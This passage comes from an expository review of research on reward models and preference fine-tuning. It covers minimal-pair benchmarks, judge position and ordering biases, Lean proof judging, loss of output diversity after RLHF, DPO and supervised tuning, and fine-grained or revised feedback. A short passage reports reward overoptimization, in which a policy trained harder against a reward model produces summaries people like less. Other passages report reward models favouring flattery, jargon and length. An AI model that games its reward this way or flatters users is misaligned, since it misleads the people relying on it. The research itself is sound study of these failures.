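STEP-GRM's 75.7% is the highest average in this comparison, but it may not be the record because the comparison leaves out strong newer models such as the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The average also combines easy, normal and hard pairs, so it can rise without models becoming more resistant to style.

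The safety pairs raise every average. Without them, the best score rises by about eight points from the 2024 Skywork model to STEP-GRM, with nearly all of the gain in maths and code. A model that writes out its reasoning can solve the maths problem itself and check each answer against the result. Scores on the chat questions, whose pairs come closest to differing in one detail, barely improve in this table. SOLAR scored 78.6% on them in 2024, higher than any model that Chen and colleagues list, although it tends to score shorter answers higher, which helps where the wrong answers are longer. The chat set has only 129 questions, so a score of 70% for any one combination of styles has a margin of error of about eight points.

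### An error inside a long answer

A wrong word is much easier to miss in an answer of several thousand words than in a concise answer about Schrödinger's cat, which has about twenty. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a version of the needle-in-a-haystack test. The researchers had Gemini 2.5, a Google model, answer 100 instructions at eight lengths each, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Then they inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase at different points in the answers. The better version of each answer got a true or harmless statement at the same point, so that neither version stood out just because it had an insertion. This produced 7,200 pairs.

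Huang and colleagues ran the test on two models, which failed in different ways. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, became less accurate as answers grew longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than errors near the beginning or end. A conventional reward model from the Skywork series was less affected by length, but its accuracy depended strongly on the error's position and was highest when the error came late in the answer. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because training pairs differ mostly in their later parts. Another likely reason is that such models usually compute the score from the hidden state at the final token, where recent text may have more influence.

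This pattern is roughly the reverse of how people read. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, the words that raters skipped were concentrated towards the end of the answers. Raters may therefore miss an error in the last paragraph because they never reach it, while the reward model may fail to penalize an error in the first paragraph because it gives that text little weight. The test covered only one model of each type, so it can't establish that all reward models show this pattern.

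### One wrong step in a proof

Formal mathematics gives the cleanest minimal pairs, because a program can confirm that one version is right and the other wrong. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. There are 50 pairs for each of five kinds of error. Only one kind produces true minimal pairs, in which the wrong proof differs from the correct one by a single small change, ideally of one to three characters. For example, a correct proof that *a* is less than *c* combines the facts that *a* is less than *b* and that *b* is less than *c*. The wrong version names these facts in the reverse order, and Lean rejects it.

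This test used language models prompted to judge the proofs, not reward models that output only a score. It presented each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and gave a model credit only if it chose the correct proof both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25% on average.

| Model | Single small change | Long, elaborate wrong proof | Python code in place of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
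| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 60% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 36% | 38% |
| Selene-1-70B, trained as a judge | 44% | 20% | 96% |
| CompassJudger-14B, trained as a judge | 28% | 2% | 100% |

Models trained to judge answers almost always detected when a proof was in the wrong language. CompassJudger's 2% on the elaborate proofs is far below chance, so it must have consistently favoured them. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better than Selene on the elaborate proofs, but about the same at spotting a single small change. With 50 pairs, each of these scores has a margin of error of up to 14 points. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the errors, which may have made them easier or harder for it to recognise. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

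The scoring rule makes the results look worse than the usual one would. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.8% over all five kinds of error. It chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when that proof came first and 69.7% when it came second, which averages to 77% on the usual scale, where guessing gives 50%. Multiplying 85.0% by 69.7% gives 59.2%, close to its score, as if the two verdicts on each pair were independent. Ulusan and colleagues ran the models with random sampling, so some of the misses may be noise that taking the majority of several verdicts would remove. Taking a majority wouldn't help DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model built to write proofs, because it almost always chose the first proof. It was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second.

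### Scoring answers one at a time

Judges usually do better when they compare two answers than when they grade each separately. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the best answer 69.2% of the time when it saw all the candidates together, but only 36.7% when it scored them individually. Ties caused much of the difference, because the benchmark counts it as an error when a judge fails to distinguish two answers and gives them the same grade.

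Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, found the same thing with the long, sourced reports that AI agents write after searching the web. Their pairs are not minimal, because the reports come from different agents, but the reports in a pair differ in length by no more than about 10%. Judges did 24.8 points better on pairs when they compared the reports directly than when they scored them separately. Most of the separate scores were 80 or 85, so reports that differed slightly in quality often got the same score.

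Conventional reward models don't have this problem with ties because they output a continuous number. But the best of them chose the better research report in 68% of pairs, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1. Part of that gap may come from the labels. Language models graded the reports using detailed rubrics, and people then removed pairs where they completely disagreed with the grades. This gives a judge that grades similarly to those models an advantage over a reward model trained on chat preferences.

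The researchers also examined 52 verdicts that at least two of three judges got wrong. In 63.5% of them, the judge relied on qualities that weren't in the rubric. In 7.7%, it dismissed true statements as fabricated because it lacked the relevant information. So a judge can detect every difference between two reports and still choose the worse one, because it gives weight to the wrong differences or has less information than the model it is judging.

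### From a correct ranking to a trained policy

Benchmarks count a correct ranking as a full success, whatever the margin. The reward model scored the correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It would get the same credit for this pair as a model that separated them by 4 points. It would lose credit only in the hard comparison, where it scored the longer wrong answer 4.66.

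Suppose there is also a longer correct answer, and the extra clause adds the same 0.19 to its score, giving 4.67. Let the reference model produce all four answers equally often. The formula for the optimum then gives these shares:

| $\beta$ | Correct answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 73% | practically 100% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

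At $\beta = 0.1$, training on a reward model that ranks both same-style pairs correctly makes answers much longer but hardly more accurate. At a very low $\beta$, a margin of 0.01 is enough only if the policy reaches the exact optimum. In practice, reinforcement learning estimates the value of an answer from samples, so a difference of 0.01 is easily lost among differences of 0.19. A benchmark that reported the margins for both the detail and style would predict the effect of training better than ranking accuracy does.

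A reward model can also rank a pair correctly for the wrong reason. "Superposition" is both the correct word and the usual one in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, so a reward model that only gives higher scores to typical text would get this pair right without capturing the physics. It would also catch many inserted errors, because false statements about well-known facts tend to be unusual. Common misconceptions would make a better test, since the wrong answer is the typical one. In the summarisation work, though, typicality doesn't fully explain the reward models' agreement with people. On pairs of summaries from the trained policy, the reward models agreed with human choices 62% of the time, while picking the summary that was more probable under the model before preference training agreed with them no more than half the time.

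Chen and colleagues measured a similar problem in models that explain their choices. When they rewarded a model only for choosing the right answer, the accuracy of its final choices rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of its judgments on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They checked those judgments against reference evaluations that another language model had compiled from human feedback.

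Only a few experiments compare benchmark scores with the performance of trained policies. Liu and colleagues did this for RM-Bench with four existing policies from the Tulu 2.5 series, which were trained from the same starting model with different reward models. When an evaluation corrected for length and formatting, scores fell less for policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy on chat. Across maths, code and safety tasks, reward-model accuracy on RM-Bench had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07). The correlation was 0.21 for an older benchmark, in which the better answer mostly comes from a stronger model than the worse one. With only four reward models, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance, and the researchers warn that the relationship may not hold for other starting models or training methods.

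High accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model with different strengths of KL penalty. With light training, people liked the summaries better. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. By then the policy was producing summaries unlike those in the comparison data. A fixed set of minimal pairs can't detect this problem, because the pairs that would reveal it hadn't been written when the test was made.

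## Experiments on trained models: how much the range of answers narrows

Researchers test how far the range of answers narrows in practice, not just at the theoretical optimum, by sampling many answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they differ.

### How researchers measure range

Suppose a model answers the same request for a coffee joke 16 times. Lexical measures count how many different words and short phrases the answers contain, usually with a correction for length. Semantic measures use a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers $e_i$, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $K$ answers, the score is the average distance over all pairs:

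$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

The score is 0 if all the embeddings are the same and close to 1 if the answers have nothing in common. Logical measures use a classifier to detect whether one answer implies or contradicts another, and they rise with the number of contradictions.

These measures can disagree. The table gives the results one would expect for two invented sets of 16 answers.

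| Measure | The same pun in 16 different wordings | Eight answers of "It is safe" and eight of "It is not safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | High | Low |
| Semantic | Low | Low |
| Logical | Low | High |

None of them accounts for quality, so a model that produces a mix of good jokes and gibberish can score higher than one that produces only good jokes.

### RLHF compared with supervised tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared two versions of LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on summarising Reddit posts. One was trained only on example summaries (supervised fine-tuning), while the other was then also trained with RLHF, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They sampled 16 summaries from each version for each of 500 posts. Each post's RLHF summaries were much more alike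 in wording and meaning, but the logical measure of diversity showed no meaningful difference between the versions. GPT-4 rated the RLHF summaries higher.

RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. The reward model alone can't explain this. When the researchers used it only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, the chosen summaries varied across posts at least as much as ordinary supervised ones.

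In their first tests on general instructions, however, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts better than long ones. They also tried to restore variety by raising the KL penalty. This lowered quality, as expected, but it also reduced the variety of answers to a single prompt. The formula for the optimum does not obviously explain this loss of variety, so it may be a poor guide to how trained policies respond to $\beta$.

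### Which stage narrows the answers

Researchers have disagreed about which stage of chatbot training narrows the range of answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based steps differ in how they affect the diversity of the model's next-token predictions and of its finished outputs. Other studies attributed the narrowing of stories to DPO and the narrowing of mathematical reasoning to supervised tuning.

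Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked at how much depends on the training data. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after every stage. The 13 checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters, were the base model and three lines of descent from it:

- **Think**, with three checkpoints, learned to reason at length before answering. Its supervised examples came from two other reasoning models.
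- **Instruct**, also with three, learned to answer directly, from a broader mix of sources that included several OpenAI models.
- **RL-Zero**, with six, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including maths, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. They removed the reasoning text before measuring anything. The table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

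| Line | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Of these stages, only DPO is preference-based fine-tuning, so preference training caused less than half of the loss of diversity in each line. Its effect depended on the diversity left by the previous stage. DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining diversity in Think and more than a third in Instruct. It slightly increased diversity on a few maths and code tasks.

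The −38 for Instruct needs care to interpret because its supervised stage started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety. Training on the broader data restored some of that variety, so narrowing at this stage is partly reversible. The supervised examples may also carry the effects of earlier preference training. Some were written by models that OpenAI had tuned on human preferences, and a model trained to imitate a narrow range of answers also produces a narrow range.

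RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, even though the developers used no KL penalty, and reward maximisation without one might be expected to leave a single answer. One likely reason is that a checking program gives every correct answer the same reward, so training does not favour one correct answer over another. Much of the remaining variety also consists of mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% right on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

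The DPO results can't show how much human raters' preference for familiar text contributes to narrowing, because the preference pairs came from models and no human raters chose between answers. The developers built most of the pairs by Delta Learning, which takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. For Instruct, they added pairs that a GPT model had judged. DPO on the Delta Learning pairs may also shift the policy towards the stronger model's typical outputs. Kirk and colleagues did use human comparisons, but with a different model and training method, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of human raters either.

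### Same meaning in different words

The semantic score, averaged over all tasks, fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers based on how similar they are. It ranges from 1 for 16 identical answers to 16 for 16 unrelated ones, and it fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

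Lexical diversity stayed level or rose. For Think's stories, the lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the final model told similar stories in more varied words. Someone who looked only at the wording would conclude that training had widened the range of answers.

Shypula et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, report almost the reverse, that preference tuning reduces variety of form but preserves variety of content. According to Karouzos and colleagues, that work adjusts for quality and finds more diversity among the good outputs of preference-tuned models. The two results may be compatible. If a base model gives 16 very different answers but 12 are useless, it offers only four usable ones. A tuned model with 16 usable answers can offer more choice, even if those answers are more alike.

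### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring semantic diversity among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. For example, tuning might reduce diversity on a maths problem from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.18 to 0.10 among the correct ones. The drop among correct answers, 0.08, is then 40% of the overall drop of 0.20. That 40% is genuine narrowing, and the rest comes from the model making fewer kinds of mistake.

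The genuine share was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow formatting instructions, and between 57% and 64% on the maths tasks. It was 38% on one set of programming exercises and less than 10% on another.

People often run a model several times and take the most common answer, but this helps less when the model's correct answers are less diverse. On GSM8K, voting this way raised the base model's accuracy by about 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that each got about 49% of a set of algebra problems right. The one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

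On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception. Think lost 79% of its semantic diversity on this task, more than its average loss. Losing variety is harmless when the correct answer remains, but here the remaining answer was often wrong.

Stories have no correct answer, so this method can't separate useful narrowing from harmful narrowing. Both Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's semantic diversity in stories, yet the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The judge may favour stories in the style of Instruct's training data, some of which came from GPT-4.1, but Think learned from other companies' models and did just as well. A base model is also easy to beat because it hasn't been trained to follow a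 writing prompt.

The judge saw one story from each model at a time, so each tuned story can win its comparison even if all 16 have the same plot. The training helps someone who asks for a single bedtime story, but not a teacher who wants thirty different ones for a class.

### Several views in one answer

A model can also become more uniform because each answer covers more ground. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on open-ended questions, including some contested yes-or-no questions. On those, the base model usually argued for one side, which could change from one sample to the next, while the chat model mostly gave both sides in each answer. The chat model's answers shared more words with one another (an overlap index of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model) and were about eleven times as long.

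The researchers call the second kind of variety Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views a society regards as reasonable. They then looked for information in the base model's answers that was missing from the chat model's. Most answers that contained such information were unhelpful, so they concluded that tuning had removed little of value.

This could account for part of the loss on contested questions in Olmo 3. Sixteen balanced answers resemble one another, which registers as collapse on a semantic measure even if every view is present. However, Lake and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge both helpfulness and coverage, and drew only five answers per question from the base model, so they could have missed rare but valuable views. Their measure of overlap may also rise with length, because long texts share more common words.

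The explanation works for questions where one answer can list the alternatives. It doesn't work for stories or jokes, since a user who asks for one joke gets only one. It also doesn't fit the short summaries that Kirk and colleagues studied, which had little room to combine everything the supervised model might have said.

### Whether lost variety is hidden or gone

A model that always tells the mugging joke may have lost the other coffee jokes, or it may still be able to tell them if asked in the right way. *Verbalized Sampling* supports the second possibility. Its remedy is to ask for several jokes with their probabilities. This is based on the idea that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution makes a varied set the most likely reply.

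The paper reports that verbalized sampling recovers about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The figure is from one task, continuing poems, and one model family, Tulu 3 with 70 billion parameters. The base model's semantic diversity was 45.4%. With ordinary requests, it fell to 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Supervised tuning therefore accounted for more of the loss than DPO, as in Olmo 3's Instruct line. With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed at about 30% at every stage.

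Much of the benefit comes simply from asking for several answers at once. The table shows averages over a group of commercial and open models. The last three columns show people's ratings of pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Semantic diversity: one at a time | List | List with probabilities | Human rating: one at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
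| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the automatic measure, a plain list achieves about 60% to 90% of the gain. Human raters agreed with that measure about jokes but saw almost no benefit from a plain list of stories, so asking for probabilities seems to matter more for longer texts. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested both methods on simple questions with many possible answers, where asking for probabilities added little or nothing. When GPT-4o gave 50 answers, a plain list covered 89.8% of the possibilities and a list with probabilities covered 84.3%, while Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities.

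Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how people use the finished model. Their main evidence comes from making the Think models skip the reasoning step. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by more on harder problems, but diversity recovered on almost none of the tasks. The experiment rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but it didn't include requests for several different answers, so their conclusion is broader than the experiment supports.

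Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether the same model could both describe a distribution and sample from it. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

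Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of possible next words, would not solve this. On some targets, the two most likely answers differed by 14 in log-probability, or odds of over a million to one. A 70–30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17, but the service's maximum is 2.

When the researchers asked for the whole distribution in one call, the model's probabilities were almost exactly right, but this test was easy because the prompt had already stated the percentages. A harder test used 100 opinion questions with real survey results and measured error as the share of probability assigned to the wrong options. GPT-4o's error was 0.46 when it answered once for each of 100 invented respondents and 0.22 when it estimated the distribution directly. The model therefore had a good deal of information about public disagreement that its individual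 answers didn't reflect.

Preference training is only partly responsible for the failure to sample. In OLMo-2, an earlier Olmo family, the average error on such targets rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning and DPO each raised the error by about the same amount. Mistral 7B also became much worse at sampling, although its developers describe only supervised tuning.

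These studies measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues compare separate answers to an ordinary request. In verbalized sampling, one call produces several answers, and the model can avoid repeating a joke because the earlier ones are in its context. Jang and colleagues check whether stated probabilities match a target. A model can fail at the first task and do well at the other two. Training narrows the answers a model gives when asked for one at a time, but much of its knowledge of the alternatives survives.

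An app could therefore ask for five jokes with their probabilities and show the user one at random, which would restore some variety without retraining. People who type an ordinary request would still get the usual joke. It is also unclear what happened to the remaining third of the diversity in the Tulu experiment. The base model's 45.4% includes poor continuations, and losing those would not matter. A better test would be to try verbalized sampling on the Olmo 3 checkpoints and check whether it brings back correct solutions that DPO had made rare.

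Further preference training may also widen the range of answers when the preference pairs reward variety. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) take answers from a base model, have the tuned model rewrite them, remove unsafe or poor ones, and build DPO pairs that favour answers unlike the others.

### Models that are too diverse

Comparing a tuned model with its base model treats the base model's range as the right one. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use human answers as the standard instead. They calculate the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divide the model's value by the human one:

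$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Here $q(a)$ is the share of the model's answers that are $a$, and $p(a)$ is the human share. If 60% of people suggest coffee and 40% tea, two people agree 52% of the time. A model that always suggests coffee has an $R$ of 1.9, so it is too uniform. One that picks each of four drinks equally often has an $R$ of 0.48, so it is too diverse, or over-dispersed.

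The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the researchers measured how similar the programs were instead of counting exact matches. Both Gemma models were too uniform, and both Qwen models were too diverse. The Qwen result may partly reflect errors, because the human programs had all been accepted as correct, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

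A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right answers. A model that suggests tea 60% of the time and coffee 40% has the same collision probability as the people in the example, with their preferences reversed. The implication does hold in the other direction. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\sum_a q(a)^2-\sum_a p(a)^2\right| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

so a model whose distribution is close enough to the human one must also have nearly the right diversity. In their experiments, supervised tuning on human answers moved models towards a ratio of 1 from both sides. On the surveys, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 after about 3,000 examples, although smaller amounts of data first made one Qwen model much too uniform. Supervised tuning has this effect because it rewards a model for matching how often people give each answer, which the usual preference objective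 doesn't do.

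## Experiments with feedback designed to carry fine distinctions

An ordinary comparison records only which answer was preferred. If fine distinctions get lost because that record contains so little information, preference-based fine-tuning should capture them better when the data show them more clearly. Researchers have tested this by changing the feedback, the pairs of answers or the judge.

### Feedback on each sentence and each kind of error

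In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had a small language model answer factual questions from supplied passages. Crowdworkers marked irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three types of error. As a baseline, the same workers compared whole answers, and the researchers trained a conventional reward model on their choices. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question.

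The reward model for missing information ordered 70.9% of its test pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the conventional one. The two models predicted different judgments, so part of the gap exists because people judge completeness more consistently than overall quality.

The trained policies differed too. On 200 test questions, people found the answers from fine-grained training more complete than those from conventional RLHF 19.5% of the time and less complete 9.5% of the time. Conventional RLHF reduced factual errors less than fine-grained training did, and it made answers more repetitive or irrelevant than they were before training. On overall quality, fine-grained training won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

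A second experiment tested the effect of location alone. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector as the reward model. One version received a single reward, $1-T_n$, where $T_n$ is the toxicity of the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. Over $n$ sentences, these rewards add up to

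$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(T_{j-1}-T_j)=T_0-T_n$$

The sentence rewards add up to the single reward plus a constant, so both versions rank texts in the same order, but only the sentence rewards indicate which sentence caused the problem. Average toxicity, measured on the most toxic of four samples per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The variety of wording hardly changed. A policy can therefore fail to learn a distinction that its reward model has captured, because a single reward at the end of a text doesn't show which words earned it.

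Developers who use separate reward models must also choose how much weight to give each one. When the researchers cut the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the share of sentences that the reward models rated as factually sound rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of text they rated as relevant fell from 64% to 43%. Fine-grained feedback makes this trade-off explicit.

### Revising an answer

Two independently written answers usually differ in ways that have nothing to do with which is better. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tried to remove these differences. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, to improve each answer with as few changes as possible. They labeled the revision as preferred and the original as rejected. One revision corrected the number of Paris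 restaurants in a list from two to three and kept the original outline.

They trained the Llama model on these pairs and on alternatives built from the same prompts. The table shows how many points the model gained on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Its score before this training was about 41%.

| Pairs | DPO, June version | APO-zero, June | DPO, August version | APO-zero, August |
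|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over original | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Better of the model's own two answers | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over the model's | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

APO-zero is a variant of DPO that pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down separately, which counteracts likelihood displacement.

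In the last row, which is the most informative control, GPT-4-turbo also supplied the preferred answers but wrote them from scratch, and the policy got worse. Good preferred answers alone therefore don't explain the gain from revisions.

The advantage over ordinary judged pairs is less certain. With APO-zero, it was 3 points on the June questions and 0.6 on the August ones. These figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen using the test questions themselves. Averaged over all checkpoints, revised pairs beat the best alternative by 1.3 points on the June questions and 0.9 on the August ones. With DPO, revised pairs did worse than judged pairs on both sets of questions, so better data helped only with a suitable training method.

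The revisions were also larger than the name suggests. The two answers in a revised pair shared 43% of their tokens on average, compared with 39% for two answers sampled from the same model, and the average edit changed over 1,100 characters. The experiment therefore supports removing irrelevant differences, but it doesn't test whether a policy can learn from pairs as close as the two sentences about Schrödinger's cat.

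### Learning from the difference between weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether the preferred answer has to be good. In a controlled experiment, they counted the bold section headings in answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9 per answer before training.

| Training data | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
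| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

DPO training picked up a difference of one heading between paired responses, and the policy extended it far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word became a heading. The pairs indicated that more headings were better, but not how many were enough. This is strong evidence that preference training can detect a small, consistent difference, but it also shows that the policy may exaggerate that difference.

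The same principle can improve accuracy. Geng and colleagues explain why with a simple classifier. Let $\theta^*$ be the correct parameters, $\theta_c$ those of a mediocre teacher and $\theta_r$ those of a worse one, all scaled to length one. A student learns to prefer the first teacher's label to the second's. When the teachers agree, their labels cancel. Over many examples, the average update points along $\theta_c-\theta_r$, and

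$$\langle \theta_c-\theta_r,\;\theta^*\rangle=\alpha_c-\alpha_r$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely each teacher's parameters align with the correct ones. If these are 0.5 and 0.3, the teachers label 67% and 60% of examples correctly. A student with an alignment of 0.8 is already right 80% of the time, so imitating either teacher would make it worse. The difference between them still has a component of 0.2 in the correct direction. It also contains errors, but with many parameters these rarely coincide with the student's own, so a limited amount of training usually helps.

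In an experiment with real language models, the researchers paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. They used these pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO. Tülu started out about as good as the larger Qwen model, and its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original preference data from Tülu's developers, which used answers from much stronger models and judgments from GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0.

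The differences in quality were not slight, however. The researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. Gains grew with the average difference in grade up to about 0.55, then levelled off. The successful 3B–1.5B pairing was above that point. Two pairings made the policy worse. In one, the 72B model's answers were preferred to the 32B model's, and in the other, to the 14B model's. In these pairings, the policy became less likely to give either answer, although both answers were probably better than its own. Geng and colleagues suspect likelihood displacement.

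### Examples that work against a bias

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used counterfactual pairs to reduce reward models' bias towards length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For the tests, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote it again to remove the exaggeration. Both versions were rewrites, so traces of rewriting couldn't identify the exaggerated one. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

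The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting, which people often liked too. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may have contributed to the reward models' bias, but the correlation doesn't prove that it did.

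The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was always the rejected one. The average gap between how often models and people preferred exaggerated versions fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Their disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap can shrink more than the disagreement because a model can prefer jargon as often as people do but in different answers. Always rejecting the exaggerated version teaches the model to prefer jargon less often, but not to recognize when a technical term is useful. Scores on a general reward-model benchmark stayed about the same. These gains are in the reward models' judgments, so they don't establish that a policy trained with those models would write better answers.

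### Checklists, rubrics and the right differences

A judge can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wanted ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the response that named the product and kept to the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same response, but its stated reasons were the emoji and clear labels. It identified none of the four points on the experts' checklist, while the stronger o3 identified three.

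Wang and colleagues turned people's written explanations into such checklists and used them to train judges. A judge received a reward only if its verdict was correct, and the reward was larger when its reasons matched the checklist more closely. The baseline judge's reward depended only on the verdict. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the checklist reward raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a harder set of reasoning questions.

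After training on verdicts alone, judges recovered 21% of the human reasons, down from 25%, whereas training with checklists raised the share to 37%. But a checklist may contain reasons that played no part in the original preference. In Wu's experiment with swapped answers, people readily justified choices they had not made.

The benefit extended to policies trained with these judges. A policy trained with the checklist-based judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On other difficult prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

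In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge first lists the differences between two answers and labels each as material or immaterial. It then writes a rubric for that pair from the material differences, checks both answers against it and gives a verdict. For the training examples, a larger model wrote the rubrics from a list of differences without seeing the full answers, which made it harder to tailor the criteria to a favoured answer. The judge's reward again depended on both a correct verdict and matching evidence.

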